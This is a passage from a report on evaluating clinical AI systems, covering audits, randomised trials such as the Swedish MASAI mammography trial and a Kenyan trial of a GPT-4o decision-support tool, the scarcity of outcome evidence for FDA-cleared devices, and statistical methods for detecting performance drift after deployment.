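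They suggest agreeing in advance on a minimum level of performance below which the hospital immediately stops using the system. That makes the decision to stop easier, since staff may depend on the system by then. But stopping suddenly can also cause harm, so the hospital needs a workable alternative.

The audit ends with a written report and a date for the next audit. The report should include errors that staff caught before they hurt anyone, because another hospital using the same system may have no one to catch them.

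### Who should carry out the audit

Developers know the most about a model, and only they can repair it. The hip audit shows that they can be candid, since some of the researchers had built the model and still published its failures. But they had no product on sale. A company has a commercial reason to choose favourable labels and test patients, and it may do so without being dishonest, as the dispute over billing codes suggests.

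Hospitals have the right patients, know how staff use the output, and are responsible for choosing the system. But many lack people with the necessary clinical and computing skills, which Liu and colleagues say standard medical courses do not teach together. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists has recommended that each imaging department appoint a radiologist to audit its AI systems regularly, but suitably trained clinicians are rare.

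An independent body would have no product to defend and could combine cases from many hospitals. Combining cases would help greatly with rare conditions, since a single hospital might take years to collect enough hips with Paget's disease. The body would still need hospitals to supply the data and explain how they use the system, and developers to grant access to it.

Liu and colleagues prefer a joint audit by developers, hospital managers and the clinicians who use the system. Together, these groups would have the knowledge to find a problem and the power to fix it, but all of them may have reasons to keep a system they have built, bought or come to rely on. An outside body could reduce the risk of bias by choosing the test cases and publishing the results. Hospitals would still need to test the system locally, because the operating point that was right for patients in Adelaide was badly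 wrong for those at Stanford.

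## Randomised trials of clinical AI

An audit can show where a system makes mistakes, but not whether patients would do better if their doctors used it. A randomised trial can test this even if nobody understands how the system works. Researchers randomly assign patients to receive either care with the system or usual care, then compare the two groups' outcomes.

If doctors could choose when to use a new tool, they might use it mostly for younger, healthier or richer patients, who would have done better anyway. Genin and Grote (2021), in *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, explain that random assignment makes these characteristics statistically independent of the care a patient receives. The groups treated with and without the tool can still differ by luck, but statisticians can calculate how large a difference luck is likely to produce. If the death rates differ by more than that,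 the tool is the likely cause. This reasoning doesn't depend on how the tool works, so it applies to a secret neural network as well as to a published points score.

Random assignment makes the groups comparable only at the start, and Genin and Grote are mainly concerned with what can go wrong afterwards. Doctors working without the tool may try harder because they know they are being compared with a machine. This is called the John Henry effect, after the railway worker in American folklore who raced a steam drill. Doctors may also give control patients extra care to make up for the missing tool. Either response would lead the trial to underestimate the benefit of a useful tool.

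### Patients, clinicians, wards or start dates

The simplest design randomises individual patients. The same doctors then treat both groups, so differences in skill largely cancel out. But doctors can learn from the tool. If a doctor learns from a sepsis alert that confused elderly patients often have an infection without a fever, she will start checking for it in control patients too, which researchers call contamination. If control patients get half the benefit this way, the measured effect halves, and a trial needs about four times as many patients to detect it.

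Randomising clinicians reduces this problem. In a trial at Kenyan clinics, described in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues gave each clinician an AI tool for all patients or for none, because they thought no one could realistically switch between working with it and without it. Randomising teams also limits what colleagues pick up from each other. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021) reports a trial that randomised 120 teams and looked for weak hearts in 22,641 primary care patients.

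The price is a larger trial, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes and each one adds less new information. The required number of patients grows by this factor:

1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

Here *m* is the number of patients per clinician, and the ICC (intraclass correlation) measures how alike one clinician's patients are. It ranges from 0, when they are no more alike than patients of different clinicians, to 1, when they are identical. With 100 patients per clinician, an ICC of only 0.01 nearly doubles the number of patients the trial needs.

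Chance is also more likely to produce unbalanced groups when a trial has few clinicians. If three senior and three junior doctors take part and three of the six are given the tool at random, there is a 10% chance that all the seniors end up in the same group. Genin and Grote cite a study of dermatologists in which less experienced doctors benefited significantly from AI advice on skin cancer. Experienced ones gained little, and did worse with the AI when they had been confident of their own diagnosis. A trial that gave the tool mostly to juniors would therefore overstate its value to a department of consultants.

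Genin and Grote prefer to assign patients to doctors first and then randomise each doctor–patient pair, so that each doctor serves as her own control. This design balances doctors' experience well between the arms but doesn't prevent contamination, in which doctors apply what they learn from the tool to control patients. It suits a tool that gives only a score, from which doctors can learn little. Randomising clinicians is safer for a tool that explains its advice in sentences, because such a tool is more likely to change how doctors treat all their patients.

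A hospital that intends to install a system everywhere can still run a randomised trial by randomising the start dates. In this design, called a stepped-wedge trial, every ward begins without the system and switches to it in a randomly assigned month. The evidence for the deterioration alert discussed earlier would have been stronger if hospitals had received it in a random order.

| What the lots decide | What this protects against | Main weakness |
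|---|---|---|
| Each patient's care | Differences between patients and between doctors | Doctors carry lessons over to control patients |
| Each clinician's or team's access | Carry-over within a clinician's or team's practice | More patients needed, and luck matters if there are few clinicians |
| Each ward's or clinic's access | Carry-over between colleagues | Even fewer units to randomise |
| Each ward's start date | Better-run wards choosing to start first | Changes over time, such as the end of a flu season, can look like an effect |

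### Mammography in Sweden

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) is among the largest trials of clinical AI. Between April 2021 and December 2022, its researchers randomised 105,934 women in the Swedish screening programme. Two radiologists normally read each woman's mammogram. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

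The researchers reported first on the cancers found, then on the cancers missed.

| Analysis | Measure per 1,000 women | AI group | Two radiologists | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 80,033 women | Cancers found at screening | 6.1 | 5.1 | 1.2 (1.0 to 1.5) |
| All women | Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 | 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51) |
| All women, after two years | Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 | 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) |

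*Augmentation or erosion?* explains that the difference in detection in the first analysis was not quite significant, so the team presented it only as evidence that detection had not fallen. The increase was clear once all the women were included. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do, and false positives did not rise significantly.

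The trial's main endpoint was the rate of interval cancers, which appear between screenings. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They had agreed to accept a rate up to 20% higher than usual, or about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. The upper end of the confidence interval was an 18% increase, so the AI narrowly met that limit.

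Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "fewer missed cancer cases". There were 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without it, but chance could easily produce that difference. The trial supports a more modest claim, that interval cancers were not much more common with AI support even though radiologists did far less reading. This result is still useful where radiologists are scarce.

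Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, but this is weaker evidence that the AI prevented missed cancers than it appears. Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, so it rises whenever screening finds more, even if the number missed stays the same. Per 1,000 women, the AI group had about 1.4 more cancers found by screening but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. The other 1.2 might have been found at a later screening, or might never have caused any problems.

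*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that the benefit is probably genuine, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since a small invasive cancer can also be harmless. The next screening round would provide better evidence, because the AI group should then have fewer cancers if the extra ones were caught early. None of the three analyses compared deaths from breast cancer.

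### Colonoscopy and the sham alerts

In computer-aided colonoscopy, software analyses the video from a camera inside the bowel and draws a box around possible polyps, growths that sometimes turn into cancer. Genin and Grote's survey uses a commentary that counted only seven completed randomised trials of medical AI in 2020, five of them in endoscopy. Most had many patients but few clinicians. The trials that reported the number of clinicians had between four and eight.

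In two of these trials, by Wang and colleagues in 2019 and 2020, endoscopists detected more polyps with the software than without it. The increase included small and very small polyps, and experts disagree about whether finding those prevents cancer. Testing this would take years and a great many patients. If 1% of people developed bowel cancer during follow-up and the software cut that to 0.9%, a trial would need about 300,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

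The 2020 trial is also a rare attempt to hide from doctors whether they had AI help. Wang and colleagues built a sham system that drew boxes around bubbles, faeces and folds in the bowel wall. In both groups, a senior endoscopist watched the alerts on a second screen and pointed them out to the operating doctor with a laser pointer.

Genin and Grote praise the aim but think the method worked against it. The trial compared doctors helped by AI with doctors deliberately distracted by a machine, which would make the AI look more helpful than it was. They also object that the distractions put patients at unnecessary risk. They suggest having a human in another room generate the control group's alerts, and adding a third group with no alerts.

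Their criticism casts more doubt on the size of the benefit than on its existence, because endoscopists also found more polyps with AI in the 2019 trial, which had no sham system. But those endoscopists knew when they had AI help, and may have looked harder because of it.

### Electrocardiograms and deaths in Taiwan

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) used death from any cause as the main endpoint in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*. According to Topol's *When Medical AI Is Lifesaving*, none of the 88 previously published randomised trials of medical AI had done so.

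The trial covered 15,965 patients at two hospitals in Taiwan. A model used each patient's electrocardiogram to estimate the risk of death, and randomisation determined whether the doctor saw the result. About one patient in ten scored above the alert threshold. For these patients, doctors in the AI group received a message that warned of a high risk of death and asked them to "intensively attend to the patient's conditions", according to The Educated Patient's *ECG Alerts Powered by AI Could Reduce Deadly Cardiac Events*.

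Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the AI group died, compared with 4.3% of the control group, or seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death over that period, was 0.83, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.70 to 0.99. The interval only just excludes 1, the value for no effect.

Topol puts the reduction among high-risk patients at seven deaths per 100. Since these were about a tenth of all patients, they account for the whole overall difference in deaths. This makes it more convincing that the warnings saved lives, because only high-risk patients' doctors received them.

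Lin and colleagues say that exactly how the warnings saved lives remains to be explained. High-risk patients in the AI group received more intensive care, and their rate of cardiac death was 0.2%, compared with 2.4% in the control group. But this difference accounts for only about two of the seven deaths prevented per 100, so most of the reduction must have been in deaths from other causes. The model's parameters are also proprietary. The trial therefore provides the kind of evidence that supporters of the Validation View ask for, a benefit to patients from a system that outsiders cannot inspect.

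One trial with such a wide confidence interval is not enough to establish the size of the effect. The same 39 physicians treated both groups, so contamination may have hidden part of the benefit. The groups also shared intensive care beds. If the alerts led doctors to move patients in the AI group into those beds, some control patients may have gone without and died. The trial would then overstate the benefit of giving the alerts to every patient's doctor. Randomising whole hospitals would avoid both problems. Several of the researchers may also profit from sales of the algorithm outside Taiwan's military hospitals, so an independent replication would be valuable.

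Other trials of AI-read electrocardiograms have used different endpoints and had different results. One trial of 43,234 patients tested alerts for heart attacks caused by a fully blocked artery. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* reports that the median time from arrival in the emergency department to reopening the artery was 82 minutes with the alerts and 96 without.

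*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* reports a trial in hospital inpatients that looked for low ejection fraction, the weak pumping of the heart that the primary care trial also targeted. Doctors ordered an echocardiogram, the scan that confirms the condition, for 17.1% of patients in the AI group and 17.3% of the control group. The hazard ratio for death was 1.00. These were secondary endpoints, but the results are consistent with each other, since an alert that doesn't lead to more scans is unlikely to save lives by detecting the condition.

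### A language model in Kenyan clinics

The trial by Agweyu and colleagues is the strongest test so far of a language model in real consultations. It took place at 16 clinics run by Penda Health in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma see patients on their own. The tool tested, AI Consult, ran OpenAI's GPT-4o in the background while officers typed their notes. It showed green if it found no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a serious one, according to NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*.

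An earlier study at Penda, which covered 39,849 visits, gave good reason to expect a benefit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reports that officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Three quarters of the officers who answered a survey said the tool had substantially improved the care they gave. But patients' own reports of how they fared did not differ significantly between the two groups.

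Between April and July 2025, Agweyu and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients cared for by 103 officers, 52 of whom had the tool. The main endpoint was treatment failure within 14 days, which experts judged from events such as death or unresolved symptoms. The results below are odds ratios adjusted for differences between clinics and officers.

| Outcome | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | Value that would favour the AI |
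|---|---|---|
| Panel rated the recorded diagnosis appropriate | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) | Above 1 |
| Panel rated the treatment plan appropriate | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) | Above 1 |
| Correct use of antibiotics | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) | Above 1 |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) | Below 1 |
| Death or hospital admission | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) | Below 1 |

Doctors who did not know which officers had the tool rated the AI group's notes and decisions clearly better. But the trial did not show that patients did better. The raw rates of treatment failure were 2.2% in the AI group and 2.0% with usual care.

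The adjusted figure is in the opposite direction, probably because the two groups were spread differently across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the control group. If some clinics have more treatment failures than others, the raw comparison mixes the effect of the clinic with the effect of the tool. The adjusted analysis is therefore the better guide, but it is compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase.

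Serious outcomes are rare in primary care, which may explain the disappointing result. One of the researchers told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* adds that many patients have conditions that clear up by themselves, so even much better decisions may barely change the results.

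Alternatively, the notes may have improved more than the care did. AI Consult responds to what officers write, so an officer might add details to clear a warning without treating the patient differently. The more direct measures of care fit this explanation. Besides the antibiotic result, the tool made no clear difference to the diagnosis or treatment of high blood pressure or to the care of malnourished children.

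Officers also left much of the advice unused. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. Officers followed it fully in only 20% of cases and partly in 57%. The panel thought the officers' decision about whether to follow it was justified in only 28%. Penda might therefore gain more from changing how officers respond than from buying a better model. But the panel rated 4% of the advice as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, so officers could not safely follow all of it.

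The team excluded 306 patients who had seen officers from both groups. This avoids contamination, but it affects how far the result applies, because patients who need a second officer may well be more complicated cases. The whole analysis included only 196 treatment failures, so excluding these patients could matter.

Language models can also help patients prepare for appointments. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared people who prepared with a Google chatbot with a control group, 802 people in the United States in all. Among the 460 who answered a survey after their visit, chatbot users reported being better prepared than the control group (73.8% compared with 62.0%). Clinicians also rated the chatbot's work more highly, but their ratings did not correlate significantly with the patients' own.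 Neither measure shows whether anyone received better treatment, and the team leaves health outcomes to future studies.

### How few devices have this evidence

Trials like these are rare. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (PLOS Digital Health, August 2026), Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues reviewed the evidence for every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025.

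| Evidence found | Devices | Share of all devices |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared or approved | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Trial results posted in the registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Trial published in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated on patient outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

The gap was widest in radiology, where only 3 of 1,059 devices had registered trials. Of the 34 trials, 28 used accuracy or another surrogate as their main endpoint, and companies sponsored 32.

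The team compiled its list of devices from the FDA's database and a catalogue kept by the American College of Radiology. It then ran an automated search of PubMed, an index of medical papers, for the names of devices and makers together with words such as "mortality" and "readmission". To find trials, it collected registration numbers for ClinicalTrials.gov, the American trial registry, from the FDA's summary pages and searched PubMed for papers that cited them.

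This method could have missed a lot of evidence. Summaries written for clearance are unlikely to mention trials that began later, and the team could not read every summary in full. The PubMed search would miss papers that didn't name the product. The team did not look systematically for unregistered studies, and companies may hold unpublished results. Trials that measured deaths only as a secondary endpoint would not have counted as evaluations of patient outcomes.

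MASAI seems to be one of the omissions. It is on ClinicalTrials.gov, and *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes Transpara as FDA-approved. Yet Abulibdeh and colleagues list no trial run in a single country outside the United States, although the location of one trial is unknown. The figure of 34 may also be slightly too high, because they classify four of those trials as retrospective.

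*FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* used a different method and found a higher figure. It examined the testing reported in device applications, of which 8.6% reported a formal clinical trial and 22.8% reported no clinical testing. But a formal trial does not necessarily measure patient outcomes. Even if Abulibdeh and colleagues missed nine in ten of the devices that had been evaluated on patient outcomes, the true share would be about 2%. Their count is therefore good evidence that such evaluations are rare, though a poor estimate of the exact number. Most of these devices reached the market by a route that does not require a new trial.

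### What a single trial leaves open

A trial tests one version of a system in one workflow. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares MASAI with two studies of other workflows. In Sweden, replacing one of two radiologists with AI raised cancer detection by 4%. In Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, AI support raised it by about 14%. The review calculates an average for the three studies but advises against using it, because they addressed different questions. A clinic that buys the software used in MASAI but has only one radiologist read each mammogram cannot assume it will get the same results.

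The system may also be out of date before the results are published. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its main endpoint in January 2026. Much of that delay was unavoidable, because interval cancers take two years to appear. The Kenyan trial needed only 14 days of follow-up per patient, but its results still came out about a year after enrolment ended, and OpenAI had released newer models by then. Newer models may well be better, but the trial did not test them, so a hospital cannot rely on its results to show that.

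Rare harms are hard to rule out. Reviewers in the Kenyan trial attributed no serious adverse events to AI Consult among the 4,693 patients analysed in its group. When researchers see no events among *n* patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). Here that limit is about 1 in 1,600, which would mean more than 600 people seriously harmed in a million visits.

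Trials also provide little evidence about particular groups of patients. Detecting a difference in benefit between men and women takes about four times as many patients as detecting an overall benefit of the same size. Comparisons involving smaller groups take even more. Of the 34 trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found, only nine reported results for any subgroup, and three reported them by race or ethnicity.

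Genin and Grote add that a trial lasting only a few weeks mostly covers the period when clinicians are getting used to a system, so it would miss later effects. Clinicians may be unusually alert at first, then learn to ignore the system or rely on it too much. Junior doctors who train with it may never develop the skills of the seniors who first tested it.

Technical failures can also distort a comparison. When clinics in Thailand began using the eye-screening system, it rejected more than a fifth of the images, and staff asked those patients to come back another day. If a trial counted only patients with usable images, well-equipped clinics and richer patients would be over-represented in the AI group. Genin and Grote recommend an intention-to-treat analysis where possible, which keeps all patients in the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not the system worked.

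### Larger trials, fuller reports and continued randomisation

Some of these objections apply mainly to the early trials. Pragmatic trials, which test a system in ordinary care with ordinary staff, can include far more clinicians than the four to eight in the endoscopy trials. The trial in Kenya had 103 clinical officers, so a few gifted individuals could hardly decide the result. Stepped-wedge trials can also run for a year or more, long enough to check whether the benefit fades as the novelty wears off.

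Better reporting helps readers judge how far a result applies to them. CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, extends the standard guidelines for reporting randomised trials. It asks researchers to describe the system, the clinical setting and how clinicians interact with the output, and to report cases in which the AI failed or misled someone. Its companion, SPIRIT-AI, covers trial protocols. Genin and Grote welcome both but note that they deliberately give no guidance on trial design. A trial that uses a misleading sham system could report it in full and still be misleading.

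The CONSORT-AI reporting rules don't make a black box transparent. Lin and colleagues published a CONSORT-AI diagram of how patients moved through their trial and the code for training a similar model, but not the parameters of the model they tested. Other researchers can examine the design and train their own version, but they need the owners' help to run the original on new patients.

Genin and Grote also want researchers to find out how a system changed decisions, by combining statistics with observation of clinicians at work. This would help hospitals evaluate new versions. If the Taiwanese alert saved lives because patients reached intensive care sooner, a hospital could check whether they still do with an updated alert, which takes much less time than counting deaths.

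A more direct answer is to keep randomising after the first trial. Each time a developer releases a new version, a hospital could give it to a random half of patients and the old version to the rest. If the hospital records already contain the endpoint, this costs little more than the update itself. A hospital could also keep a small control group without the system, but the small group would make the comparison slow. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in Taiwan, hospitals would need about 24,000 patients if they withheld the alert from half of them, and about 72,000 if they withheld it from a tenth. They would also have to justify withholding an alert that had already reduced deaths in a trial, which is easier when the model or the patients have changed enough to put the old result in doubt.

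## Detecting drift after deployment

Few hospitals will keep randomising patients for as long as they use a system, so most have to rely on monitoring data from routine use. Finding out whether the model is right can take months, and the quickest checks do not measure this.

### Kinds of drift

The patients may change, as when a model trained on elderly people is then used on younger ones (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025, *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*). The same signs still indicate the same disease, but many of the patients are of a kind that was rare in the training data.

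Equipment and record-keeping can change even if the patients don't. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) mentions a new test for troponin, a protein released by damaged heart muscle, whose results are not comparable with the old test's. The paper classes both this and a changed patient mix as covariate shift, in which the inputs change but their relationship to the disease does not. The term fits a new test only loosely, because the same reading may no longer mean the same thing.

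A change in how common a disease is, such as the rise in flu every winter, is called label shift. A model trained where 10% of patients have sepsis will tend to underestimate the risk where 20% do.

In concept drift, the link between signs and disease changes. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* describes a model trained before vaccines existed to predict death from COVID-19. A vaccinated patient with the same age and scan would be much less likely to die, so the model would greatly overestimate the risk. Treatment that staff give in response to the model's alerts can have a similar effect.

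Finally, the developer may change the model. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model, took the same radiology examination twice, several months apart. Its answers differed on 25.5% of the questions.

### Watching the inputs

A hospital can compare its current patients with those from a reference period in which it knows how well the model worked. One common measure of the difference is the population stability index:

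1. Divide an input, such as age, into bands and record the share of reference patients in each.
2. Record the shares for the current month.
3. For each band, subtract the old share from the new one and multiply the result by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old.
4. Add up the results and raise an alarm if the total exceeds a limit.

Suppose 20% of reference patients were under 40, 50% were 40 to 69 and 30% were 70 or over, and the shares are now 40%, 45% and 15%. The three terms are 0.139, 0.005 and 0.104, which add up to about 0.25. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, reports that financial firms often use a limit of 0.2, so this change would raise an alarm. Solozobov also warns that such limits lack a theoretical basis and known error rates.

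Monitoring software first converts each image into a list of numbers that describe its appearance, because images don't fall into bands. It can then measure the distance between two sets of images and use a permutation test to check whether chance could explain that distance. For example, the software might pool 200 reference images with 200 new ones, divide them at random into two groups of 200, and measure the distance again. It repeats this 999 times. If hardly any random division produces a distance as large as the one between the reference and new images, the images have probably changed.

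### Watching the outputs

The simplest output to watch is the alert rate, the share of patients whom the system flags. If a system normally flags 10% of patients, a hospital with 1,000 patients a week should expect about 100 alerts a week, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 9.5. A control chart plots the weekly count and raises an alarm when it is more than three standard deviations from the average, in this case below 72 or above 128. For a clinic with 100 patients a week, the limits are 1 and 19, so the alert rate would have to roughly double before a single week raised an alarm.

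The alert rate is easy to misread. The hypothetical system from earlier in this report had 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 2% of its patients were sick. The table shows its alert rate after each of three separate changes.

| Change | Alert rate |
|---|---|
| None | 11.6% |
| Disease frequency rises from 2% to 4% | 13.2% |
| Specificity falls from 90% to 88% | 13.6% |
| Sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% | 11.4% |

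With 4,000 patients, a chart would have at least an even chance of detecting the change in disease frequency or the change in specificity, but it would not show which had occurred. The fall in sensitivity is the most dangerous of the three changes because it doubles the number of missed cases, but it lowers the alert rate by only 0.2 percentage points. A chart would need data from more than 200,000 patients to have an even chance of detecting it.

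Monitoring the full distribution of a model's scores reveals more than counting its alerts. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a model that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays. When the researchers introduced images from another manufacturer's equipment, a statistical test on the model's output probabilities detected the change, and the AUC fell.

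### Watching performance against labels

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running score of errors, so that a moderate decline eventually adds up to an alarm. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* cites work by Prathapan and colleagues that applied these charts to AI performance. To watch for a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, a hospital could proceed as follows:

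1. Start the score at zero.
2. Each time doctors confirm that a patient has the disease, check whether the system flagged that patient.
3. Add 6 points if the system missed the case and subtract 1 if it caught it, but never let the score fall below zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the score reaches 20.

A miss counts for more than a correct alert because it is much stronger evidence of decline. Misses are twice as likely at 80% sensitivity as at 90%, while correct alerts are only slightly less likely. Four misses in any eight consecutive cases are enough to raise an alarm.

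If sensitivity is still 90%, this chart gives a false alarm about once every 250 cases. If sensitivity has fallen to 80%, the alarm comes after about 37 cases on average. Raising the limit above 20 would make false alarms rarer but delay the detection of a real drop.

### How long labels take

A hospital could instead test sensitivity once, after collecting a fixed number of cases. For a one-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80%, the number is:

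*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

Here 1.645 and 0.842 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. All 69 patients must have the disease, because sensitivity is measured only in patients who have it. A clinic that sees 500 patients a month, 2% of whom are sick, has 10 cases a month and needs about seven months. If each diagnosis takes another three months to confirm, the clinic learns of the problem after ten months. In the first seven months, the system will have missed about 14 cases instead of 7.

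The CUSUM chart would usually be quicker, taking nearly four months plus the wait for diagnoses, but it can produce false alarms for as long as it runs. The figure of 69 cases also depends on the original sensitivity being exactly 90%. If the 90% was estimated from a small study, the clinic needs more cases. For a group that makes up a tenth of patients, collecting 69 cases would take nearly six years.

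These calculations assume that the clinic eventually learns about the patients the system missed. If some of those patients go to another hospital, sensitivity will look better than it is. Testing a random sample of cleared patients would solve this, but at 90% sensitivity and specificity only about one in 440 cleared patients has the disease.

Pooling results across clinics helps when the same change affects many of them, such as a software update. Ten similar clinics would collect 69 cases in three weeks. Pooling is less useful if only one clinic has bought a new scanner, because results from the other nine will dilute its errors.

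### Decline with unchanged inputs

Monitoring only inputs and outputs avoids the long wait for labels, but it can fail, as Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) show in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*. They used a survey of mental health in technology workplaces to train a model that predicts whether a person has sought treatment. Its predictions depended heavily on whether people said that their mental health interfered with their work.

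The team then simulated the survey and weakened the link between interference and treatment in 20 steps until it was half as strong. This represented employees who still struggled at work but increasingly tried to help themselves instead of seeking professional treatment.

The model's precision (positive predictive value) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and its AUC from 0.85 to 0.74. The team tried three kinds of unsupervised monitor, which work without labels. Two compared the distributions of individual answers, and the third checked whether the usual relationships between answers still held. None gave a reliable signal. One measure sometimes crossed its alarm limit, but it first did so when the drift was still tiny, and its alarms were unrelated to the size of the drift.

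This failure was unavoidable because the team deliberately kept the distribution of inputs the same. Monitoring the model's outputs would not have helped either, since a fixed model gives the same outputs for the same inputs. The study used simulated answers to a workplace survey, so it shows that such a decline is possible, but not how common it is in hospitals. Solozobov found the same pattern in about 590,000 financial transactions. His combined checks detected every simulated drift that changed the inputs, but not drift that changed only the relationship between the inputs and fraud.

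Real changes often affect both patients' risk and the mix of patients. Vaccination changed the risk of death from COVID-19, but it also changed who came to hospital, and an input check could have detected that second change.

### Chest X-rays during the pandemic

Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, used 90,581 chest X-ray studies taken at Massachusetts General Hospital between July 2019 and June 2021. They trained a model on the first three months to detect nine findings, and used the next three months as the reference period. For each day, they measured how much the previous 30 days of images differed from the reference in appearance, metadata and model outputs, and combined these differences into one score with an alarm limit of 10.

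The score rose sharply in mid-March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and stayed high. It had given no false alarms before Massachusetts declared an emergency on 10 March. The model's performance also became less stable, much more so for some findings than for others. The table gives the share of 30-day periods in which the AUC stayed within its normal range.

| Finding | Drift score below 10 | Drift score 10 or above |
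|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 71.1% | 4.9% |
| Lung opacity | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| Fluid around the lungs | 100% | 88.5% |
| Fluid in the lungs | 84.5% | 81.0% |

A score outside the normal range did not always mean that the model had gotten worse. The model became less accurate at detecting enlarged hearts but more accurate at detecting lung opacity. Merkow and colleagues call a high score a "sensitive but not specific" sign of changed performance, so an alarm is a reason to collect labels, not proof of a decline. An earlier version of the score looked more dependable in *CheXstray* (Soin, 2022), where it agreed with measured performance in tests on simulated drift.

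The study covers 713 overlapping 30-day periods but only one major event, so it cannot show how often the alarm would go off in ordinary years or whether it would detect a subtler problem, such as a new scanner. The alarm also stayed on for more than a year, so a hospital would have to choose a new reference period before the alarm could warn of anything else.

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Ontario (*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, 2024). The model's average AUC across 14 findings barely changed during the first wave of COVID-19. A check that combined the images' appearance with the model's outputs detected a change, but late. In an average over many findings, gains on some can cancel out losses on others. When the team simulated other changes, results for single findings were more sensitive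 than the averages.

The check's sensitivity depended heavily on the number of images. When Kore and colleagues gradually raised the share of men, the check detected a 40% increase with 4,000 images but never came close to detecting the change with 500. A small hospital might need months to take 4,000 chest X-rays. Sensitivity also varied with the type of patient, for reasons the team could not explain. The check detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in those over 65 only when it reached 30%.

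### Seven hospitals in Toronto

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, monitored a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. Using records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals, they looked for changes in the distribution of the model's outputs, a method that needs no labels.

The monitor detected a shift when a model was moved from community hospitals to academic ones, but not in the opposite direction. At one hospital, it detected changes in how many patients had D-dimer and BNP blood tests. After the change in BNP testing, the model's AUC for patients with diseases of the nervous system fell by 0.26. But the monitor detected no shift when two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test.

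The team also detected no shift over the pandemic period as a whole. A shift appeared only when they looked at 14 days at a time, and it coincided with the first wave in April 2020. Short periods are better for catching brief changes but contain fewer patients, so a hospital may need to watch both short and long ones.

### Harmless changes

A change that doesn't matter may also set off an alarm. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, deliberately made such changes in two chest X-ray models. Each model summarises an image as 1,024 numbers, then calculates its outputs from them. The team altered the numbers in ways that cancel out in the final calculation, so the outputs stayed the same.

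A monitor that tracked the internal numbers raised an alarm for all six of these harmless changes, while one that tracked the outputs raised none. The team also altered the images themselves in 30 ways, such as blurring them or changing their brightness. The internal monitor raised an alarm in 97% of these tests and the output monitor in 52%.

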